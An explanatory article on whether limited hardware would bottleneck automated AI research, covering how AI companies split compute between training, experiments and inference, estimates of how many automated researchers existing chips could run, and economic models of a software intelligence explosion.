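# Compute as a bottleneck on AI progress: whether automating AI research requires more hardware

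## What a compute bottleneck would be

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing work that hardware can do. People measure it in arithmetic operations, chips, or the cost of buying or renting chips. The common unit is the H100, a processor that Nvidia sells for AI work. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power in 2026 is equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

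A compute bottleneck would be a state in which additional researchers, human or AI, add little to progress because they have too little hardware to work with. AI companies need compute to build and run their models, and they are giving those models a growing share of their own research. If the models eventually do all of it, progress could become much faster than it is today. But the research would still need hardware, and new chip factories and data centres take years to build. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether a bottleneck will occur and how much it would limit progress.

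### What companies use compute for

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, the long computation that produces a released model. Thousands of chips process a huge body of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

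Before a company commits that much hardware, its researchers spend a long time finding out what works. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), this work includes running experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Experiment compute is the hardware time used to test ideas in this way. Together with the final runs, it makes up most of a company's R&D compute, which is all the compute used to develop models rather than serve customers. Final runs were only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

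Running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute. Companies run models for their own research as well as for customers, and this internal use has grown very fast. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for that model, reported that the share of research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it may still be small. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more direct measure. Until June 2026 the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

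Customers and researchers draw on the same stock of chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, capped its customers' usage at peak hours in early 2026, and it also schedules training around those hours, according to a source cited in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). OpenAI's records give one example of how quickly chips can be reassigned. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the hardware assigned to training work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, and increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. The episode involved one type of training inside the research division, so it is little evidence of how readily OpenAI would take chips away from paying users.

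Still, a company's shortage of compute for research depends partly on how much it chooses to allocate to other uses. If its researchers are waiting to run experiments, it could free up compute by turning customers away, but revenue from customers pays for the next batch of chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found in Anthropic's share prospectus that compute was its largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that it took in a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute.

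### When AI does the research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as AI that can, on its own and at equal cost, make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. A company could have such a system and still use human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached a lesser goal by September 2026, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

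Such a system could set off a loop in which automated researchers make AI software more efficient or more capable, the same chips then run more or better researchers, and these find the next improvements sooner. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of this kind while hardware stays fixed. Nobody expects hardware to stay fixed in practice. OpenAI, for example, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The assumption of fixed hardware isolates what software could do alone. It also reflects a difference in speed. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

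Writers set different thresholds for an "explosion", which explains some of their disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues require only that AI be sufficient to accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute, so a mild acceleration would qualify. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of advances compressed into months or less. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines the event as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

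Automation alone does not guarantee any of these. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that this loop can stall if good ideas become harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve, or if an input the researchers need runs short. Compute is the leading candidate for that input.

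### Effective compute

Forethought's definition uses the concept of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips this year and 300,000 of the same kind next year. Over the same year, its researchers make their methods three times as efficient. The 300,000 chips can now do what 900,000 would have done with last year's methods, so effective compute has grown 3 × 3 = 9 times. After another year at the same rates, it will have grown 81 times. If the company had stayed at 100,000 chips, effective compute would have taken two years to grow 9 times.

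These rates are close to real ones. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, and cite one that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The efficiency figure is much less certain, since the estimates they collect range from 1.5 to 10 a year depending on which parts of training and which model sizes they cover. At a factor of 3 a year, software progress alone would take about ten and a half years to produce the 100,000-fold gain that Forethought's definition of an explosion requires within one year.

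The multiplication treats a chip and an idea as interchangeable, but some ideas yield large gains only on a large amount of hardware. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues note that it brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small gains in little ones. Efficiency grew in the past while hardware was also growing, and might have grown more slowly otherwise.

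The term also applies to running models, where it means something different. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate how many AI researchers a company can run at once by multiplying the quality of its algorithms by its inference compute, then dividing by the compute that one AI researcher needs. More efficient training produces a better model on the same hardware, while more efficient inference lets the company run more copies of a model. Nobody has a settled way to convert one kind of gain into the other.

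### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Whether a shortage of hardware would stop the loop depends on how well other inputs can substitute for hardware. Suppose each oven in a bakery can bake 100 loaves an hour and each baker can shape 50. One oven and two bakers produce 100 loaves an hour, and a third baker adds nothing because the oven is full. Bakers and ovens are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. The scarcer one limits output and is called the bottleneck. If the owner buys a second oven, the three bakers produce 150 loaves an hour, and they become the bottleneck because the ovens could bake 200.

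By contrast, kneading by hand and kneading by machine are substitutes. A bakery without a mixer can hire more workers and sell just as much bread.

Many cases fall in between. The third baker might load the oven more tightly and burn fewer loaves, raising output from 100 to 110. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of just one raises output only up to a ceiling. Above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1, each extra worker adds less than the last, but output has no ceiling.

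AI research uses both hardware for experiments and research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and planning, whether people or machines do it. Whitfill and Wu set out both sides of the argument over whether more labour can make up for limited hardware. Abundant labour could replace some experiments by designing them more carefully, choosing better ones, and working out details on small runs before starting large ones. Sceptics argue that ideas must eventually be tested in experiments that take a lot of compute, however clever the people or machines who thought of them.

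Even if compute and research labor are complements, the ceiling on the speed of software progress may be far above the present pace. Forethought applied economists' estimates from other parts of the economy to AI and got ceilings from 2 to about 100 times today's speed. A ceiling of 2 times would rule out anything like an explosion, while one of 100 times would hardly matter for the first several doublings.

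A bottleneck can also move, as it did in the bakery. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. So if hardware is not a bottleneck while people still do much of the work, that is weak evidence about whether it will be one after they stop.

### Three questions about hardware

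Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs to AI progress that could run short: human labour, data, compute for training, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for experiments. The three uses of compute raise separate questions, but people often say that AI progress "needs more compute" without specifying which use they mean.

*Must companies train models on more hardware before the models can automate AI research?* GPT-6, which OpenAI released in 2026, still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Larger training runs might close such gaps, but so might better methods on the same chips. If automation required 9 times the effective compute, the company in the earlier example would reach it in one year if its hardware kept growing and in two years if it didn't. If automation depends on methods that work only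 at large scale, better software alone would not be enough.

*Is there enough hardware to run many automated researchers?* Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference hardware could run 20 million of them, with an uncertainty of ten times in either direction. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that the hardware can generate in a day by the half a million or so that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that the company would leave no inference capacity for customers. Even with a large discount for both assumptions, the number is far above the few thousand researchers the leading companies employ.

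Once automated researchers are running, a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold them back, even if there were twenty million of them. Greater efficiency helps if small tests suffice, because each test then needs less hardware, but not if the tests have to be near-frontier experiments, which use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu explain this with the ratio of a company's research compute to the compute it uses for its largest training run. If the two are equal, the company can run one full-size test. Tripling efficiency makes that test three times as powerful, but it does the same for the training run the test has to match, so the company can still run only one. If tests a thousandth of the size gave reliable answers, it could run a thousand.

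These questions can have different answers, but people often use a fact about one to argue about another. For example, *How many AI researchers could OpenAI run?* does not directly address whether those researchers would have anything to test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and excludes training and experiments.

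More hardware for running AI researchers may partly make up for a shortage of hardware for experiments, at least on research tasks small enough to fit in a benchmark. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, measured Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier, the factor by which its ideas raised efficiency. The multiplier rose as the model used more inference compute for thinking.

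### Three views

Companies can automate AI research with roughly the chips they already have, and better software will then keep speeding up progress.

A compute bottleneck would mean that models cannot take over AI research, or cannot accelerate it for long, until companies have more chips and power for training and experiments.

Under a compute bottleneck, automated researchers would speed up AI progress, but a limited supply of experiments would keep the gain far smaller than one would expect from their number.

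## How much compute training, experiments and automated researchers each use

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Outsiders estimate the split from stock-market filings, investor documents reported in the press and satellite images of data centres. These estimates are good enough to show that final training runs account for a small part of compute spending. The amount of compute automated researchers would need is far less certain.

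### How companies divide their spending

The most complete breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and about $2 billion on inference for customers. Only around $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

The OpenAI totals come from documents that were sent to investors in September 2024 and obtained by The Information and The New York Times. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years. Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion may be only part of the full amount. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which makes the full amount $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, for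 a total of $5 billion in R&D compute. If the period were four years, the total would be $7 billion, and the share used for final training runs would fall from a tenth to about 7 per cent.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run by multiplying its ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges is roughly 63,000 chips for 122 days at a little over $2 an hour, or about $390 million, so this one model accounts for most of the half-billion dollars. For the final runs of GPT-4o and the smaller models, Epoch AI estimated how many arithmetic operations the training took and converted them into rental costs.

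The spending documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and they probably left out Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models in its own products. But OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money, which fits a compute bill of this size.

Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to check whether it was unusual. Both had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about its Hailuo video models. Excluding those models' final runs lowers it to about 12 per cent, which is too low because the total spending still includes research on Hailuo.

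The public figures for Anthropic, and for OpenAI after 2024, separate R&D from serving customers but don't separate final training runs from experiments. The table combines Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending with its estimates for OpenAI.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
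| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | roughly the same | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic row uses the company's projections from December 2025, as reported by The Information. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion from a reported 40 per cent gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. Spending has since exceeded these figures. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $6.8 billion for compute in all of 2025, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

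The table sorts compute by purpose, but a good deal of R&D compute also goes to running models. Developers run models to write artificial training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the results, and generating the attempts takes much of the hardware time.

### Why experiments cost more than the final run

A company does one final training run for a model but tests many ideas for it. If the final run costs $390 million, a test at a hundredth of the size costs $3.9 million, and a hundred such tests cost as much as the final run. Ten tests at a tenth of the size would also cost that much. Companies at the frontier also have many plausible directions to explore and nobody to copy, so they pay for many tests of ideas that don't work.

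Idle hardware also explains part of the difference. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because researchers wait between runs, jobs fail, and people stop to debug. Experiments' share of spending therefore overstates their share of the actual computing. If final runs used their chips twice as efficiently as everything else, a company that spent 10 per cent of its R&D money on final runs would do about 18 per cent of its R&D computing in them.

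If exploration is the expensive part, companies behind the frontier should be able to skip much of it by learning from the leaders, and should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would be one way to learn from a leader. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, spends a share close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

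GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, may be the clearest case of experiments limiting a final training run. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in method. Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text, followed by post-training, in which it practises particular skills, such as solving mathematical problems or writing code.

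Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then companies developed methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer, and post-training began to pay off much more. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a company cut pre-training by a factor of about ten and get the same performance. In its illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training give way to $20 million and $2 million. (The $200 million is a round number, lower than the cost of GPT-4.5 worked out above.)

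OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 and got something better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't do this because it lacked the time and compute for the experiments. The methods were immature and needed a lot of testing, and each test takes more compute on a larger model because the model has to work through all the practice problems. OpenAI also needed more good practice material than it had, and it was under commercial pressure because Anthropic's models had been outperforming its own at coding.

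This is an outsider's reconstruction, and OpenAI may have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve. But its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final run of its main model shrank. Most of the extra money probably went to experiments and other development work. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to go back to larger runs. Post-training had been inexpensive to scale up because it started from a small base, but Epoch AI thought that could continue for only another year or so.

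### How many automated researchers the hardware can run

Chan and colleagues roughly estimated how many automated researchers a company could run by dividing the tokens its chips can generate by the tokens a model needs to do one person's work. Here is the calculation for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

1. *Chips.* By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. About half of its compute that year went to inference, which gives 870,000.
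2. *Tokens per second.* Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which Denain, Ho and Sevilla wrote in October 2025, has a smaller stock of 480,000 inference chips generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is 460 tokens per chip per second. At the same rate, 870,000 chips generate 400 million tokens a second, or 1.4 trillion an hour.
3. *Tokens per researcher-hour.* METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a set of software tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A middle value is 300,000.
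4. *Researcher-equivalents.* Dividing 1.4 trillion by 300,000 gives nearly 5 million at any moment. Since the chips run day and night, they do the work of about 14 million people on eight-hour days.

Two estimates, one from hardware and one from usage, give some support to the 19 trillion tokens in the second step. The 480,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, and GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter more for outside developers, that makes 20 trillion. The usage estimate counts only what customers requested, so the chips may have been able to produce more.

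Epoch AI's own estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate was based on fewer chips and combined the METR figures with a second measure, based on the speed of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. If one token from GPT-5 were worth one token of human thought, the same chips could replace 80 million people.

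Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million is close to the example's 14 million, but they follow Epoch AI's method, so the agreement is a weaker check than it looks. They also start with about half as many tokens per day but allow only 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, a fifth of what the METR tasks imply, so the two differences partly cancel.

A calculation that doesn't use tokens gives a much lower figure. If running a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is very uncertain, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would be enough to run about 100,000 brains. That is still many times the number of researchers at any AI company.

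#### Which assumptions matter most

The result depends most on how many tokens an hour of research takes. At 30,000 tokens, the speed of human thought, the example yields 48 million researchers at any moment. At 1 million tokens, the top of the METR range, it yields 1.4 million. The number of tokens per hour may also rise with the length of the task. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that tasks which take a skilled person longer demand more compute, and that newer models benefit more than older ones from extra compute. A project that lasts months could therefore need many more tokens per hour than the short tasks in these tests.

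According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens, or about 200 million per agent per day. Taken at face value, that rate would cut the number of agents in the example to around 170,000. But his $1.3 million bill works out at about $2 per million tokens, while GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, so most of the tokens were probably text that the agents read, often repeatedly, which costs much less than text they write. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost at roughly $13,000 per agent per month, or about $3,000 with a more economical setup.

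The number of operations per token depends on the size of the model. Epoch AI's range for this number spans a factor of six, and a model good enough to replace expert researchers might be larger than GPT-5. Epoch AI also estimates that inference uses 5 to 30 per cent of the chips' capacity, which is another factor of six. Long tasks tend towards the low end, because chips working through a long document spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

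Falling costs, by contrast, could allow more automated researchers to run on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that decline comes from cheaper hardware, so the number of researchers on a fixed set of chips would grow more slowly than 13-fold a year, but a year or two of such progress could still more than offset the extra compute needed to run a model several times larger.

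The count of chips is comparatively certain, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI estimated monitoring the agents adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. That matters even less, since it would reduce the number of researchers by about a sixth.

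All of these figures are human equivalents for work the models can already do. If a model can't do some part of a research project, five million copies of it may not be able to either.

### What companies spend on research agents now

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of actual use. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at the prices outside developers pay, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median was near zero in February and about $150 in June. An October analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that researchers' spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

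The agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, or about one agent running around the clock for every person on the staff. Running time is a poor measure of how much useful research the agents did. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

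OpenAI hasn't said what the total cost is, but its two figures set a minimum. If a tenth of the staff each use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40 per cent at least $600, the average across all staff is at least $940 a day. If the research organisation has 3,000 people, which is a guess, they use at least $2.8 million a day, or about $1 billion a year. That is 2 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. The average could be well above the minimum if a few people use far more than $7,000. But outside prices normally include a profit, so the agents probably cost OpenAI less than these amounts.

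Spending on compute for the agents is 2 per cent of the budget and can't keep doubling every month for long. Six more doublings after August would bring it to $64 billion a year by February 2027, more than the entire 2026 budget. Either the growth will slow or chips will have to be moved to the agents from other uses.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how AI companies allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, twice the share of safety work. If that figure includes experiments that AI systems launched, then running the systems themselves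 took less than 12 per cent.

### Competition for the same chips

At the rates in the worked example, one H100-equivalent can run five to six automated researchers at once. OpenAI could run 10,000 of them, several times its likely research staff, on about 1,800 chips, or 0.1 per cent of what it had at the end of 2025. This would take a negligible amount of compute away from experiments. A million would need about 180,000 chips, a fifth of the 870,000 that went to R&D, leaving 690,000 for testing their ideas.

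A test one-hundredth the size of the GPT-4.5 training run takes about 77,000 chip-days. With all 870,000 R&D chips, 3,000 human researchers could run about 4,100 such tests a year, or between one and two each. A million automated researchers using the remaining 690,000 chips could run about 3,300 a year, so each would wait about 300 years to run one. Much smaller tests would shorten the wait, if their results were reliable.

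Demand for experiments seems to rise with the use of agents. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, and that the increase coincided with heavier use of its coding agents. The company also had much more compute by then, so the agents may not account for the whole increase.

A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research. If OpenAI had turned away every customer at the end of 2025, it would have gained 870,000 chips for research but lost most of its revenue. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, and that the developers may be unable to move the chips used for this to research.

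Even if they got every customer's chip, the million automated researchers would have about 1.6 chips each for experiments, compared with 290 each for the 3,000 people in the example. Matching that ratio would take 290 million chips, more than fourteen times the world's current stock.

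## The case that existing hardware is enough

People who think existing hardware is enough accept that a million automated researchers would have few chips each for experiments. They argue that better software would do more with the same chips, so a company could run more researchers and more experiments next month than this month without buying hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025) make this argument at length in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They conclude that software progress on fixed hardware could plausibly keep getting faster, but they don't predict that it will.

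### The feedback loop

Once AI does the research instead of people, a better training method gives a company more researchers as well as better models.

Eth and Davidson expect this staff to do the work of millions of top human researchers. For comparison, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Davidson's guess that only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today.

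The first automated researchers could need a lot of computation. If one needed thousands of seconds of computation to match a second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency gains would soon reduce the computation needed. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and guess that full automation would shorten that to a month or two.

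Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers, who together write four papers in the next two months. Progress therefore speeds up if the next doubling takes fewer than four papers and slows down if it takes more. Three papers would take the pair six weeks, and six would take them three months.

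### When progress accelerates

Economists use an equation for this. Let A be software efficiency and R be research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. On the right, δ is a constant that covers everything held fixed, including the compute for experiments. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them are working on the same ideas. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

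growth rate = δ · R^λ / A^β

With human researchers, research labour (R) grows only as fast as companies can hire. Efficiency (A) grows at a steady rate if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, in which case efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

With full automation on fixed hardware, R is proportional to A, since twice the efficiency means twice the researchers. Putting A in place of R, and letting δ absorb the constant of proportionality, gives

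growth rate = δ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last. The equation includes only the number of researchers, but models also get smarter, so Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers would.

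Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days and no effort is duplicated (λ = 1). At r = 0.8, β is 1.25, so each doubling needs 2^1.25 = 2.38 times as much research as the last. The workforce has only doubled, so the second doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the first, or about 36 days. At r = 1.5, β is 0.67 and each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research, so the second doubling takes 0.79 times as long, or about 24 days.

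| Doubling of efficiency | Days needed at r = 0.8 | Days needed at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 36 | 24 |
| 3rd | 42 | 19 |
| 4th | 50 | 15 |
| 5th | 60 | 12 |
| 6th | 71 | 9 |
| Total for a 64-fold gain | 290 | 109 |

At r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after about 145 days, so the equation must stop applying before then. At r = 0.8, progress slows throughout, but efficiency still grows about 120-fold in the first year. A value below 1 therefore rules out acceleration but not a very fast first year. Duplicated effort brings the two cases closer together. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last at r = 0.8, and 0.87 times as long at r = 1.5.

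Human population growth is a historical example of r above 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, point out that the world's population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people meant more farmers and more ideas about how to farm. Population growth has since stopped accelerating, and they expect any acceleration in AI to end eventually too.

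Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson give a range of about 0.5 to 2 on fixed hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 per cent chance that software alone would drive accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

### Why the argument concentrates on software

AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips or by building more of them with robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, think these two loops are more likely than the software loop to eventually produce accelerating progress, with a chance of about 65 per cent for chip design and 80 per cent for chip production. But both are slower than the software loop. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improving an existing one takes much less. A new chip design can go into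 production within weeks, but Nvidia's sales of AI chips have been doubling only about once a year, so replacing the existing stock would take about a year. New chip factories take several years to build.

They also expect AI companies to automate software research before chip design. These companies can record their own researchers' work and train models on it, whereas specialists at other firms hold much of the knowledge behind chip-making and pass it on in person. If software alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, a software-driven one would probably come first and with the least warning.

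Even three months is a long time to train a model if efficiency is doubling every few weeks. Eth and Davidson treat training time as one of two main obstacles, along with the limited compute for experiments. They argue that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tested this in a simulation. Each time the pace of software progress doubled, they required training time to halve, which used up one doubling of efficiency. In a typical accelerating case, efficiency then had to double six times instead of five before the pace of progress doubled. Adding this requirement changed their forecasts by no more than about two percentage points.

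### More than one route to better AI

The shortage of compute for experiments is a more serious problem, and Davidson considers it one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. In its 2025 essay on compute bottlenecks, Forethought replies that research needs chips only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

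A fixed stock of chips would still limit the number of near-frontier experiments. Davidson points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it used to. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson argues that it didn't. But the number of researchers and the total compute for smaller tests also grew over that decade. The history therefore gives some reason to think that progress can continue with fewer near-frontier experiments, but it can't show that progress could become ten times faster on the same chips.

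Davidson's broader argument is that there are several routes to better AI, and a compute limit would have to block all of them:

- Researchers could run experiments at a small scale and extrapolate the results to large models.
- They could design experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early.
- They could improve the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages.
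- They could use today's models to produce better training data for the next ones.

If these routes need different amounts of compute, automated researchers can concentrate on the ones that need least. Davidson compares this with an idea from the economist Charles Jones. A factory that suddenly gets many more workers has too few machines to use most of them at first, but over the years people invent ways of working that need fewer machines per worker. A company with millions of fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise its research in days or weeks.

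This argument works only if at least one route needs little extra compute and also produces large gains. Scaffolding needs little extra compute, but Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that gains from scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning might run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training data may produce larger gains, but making it can take a lot of compute. A company could follow several limited routes one after another, though nobody knows how large the total gain would be.

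### A forecast of how much and how fast

Davidson and Houlden also used their simulation to estimate how much progress a software intelligence explosion would bring. They assume that AI has fully automated research and that compute stays constant from then on. They measure progress in years of AI progress at the recent pace, from hardware and software combined. One such year is roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. Three years is about the progress between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

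They give a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten would. The probabilities of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. Davidson's earlier estimate is broadly consistent with these, at a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, which is five years of progress on this scale.

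To get these figures, they chose a range for each of four uncertain quantities, drew values at random from the ranges, and calculated the path of progress for each draw.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
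| Doublings in the pace of progress from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Their formula treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, so increasing labour alone speeds up progress by much less than 900 times. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers gives a smaller factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because some effort is duplicated. Together these make progress about 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have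 found the easiest improvements.

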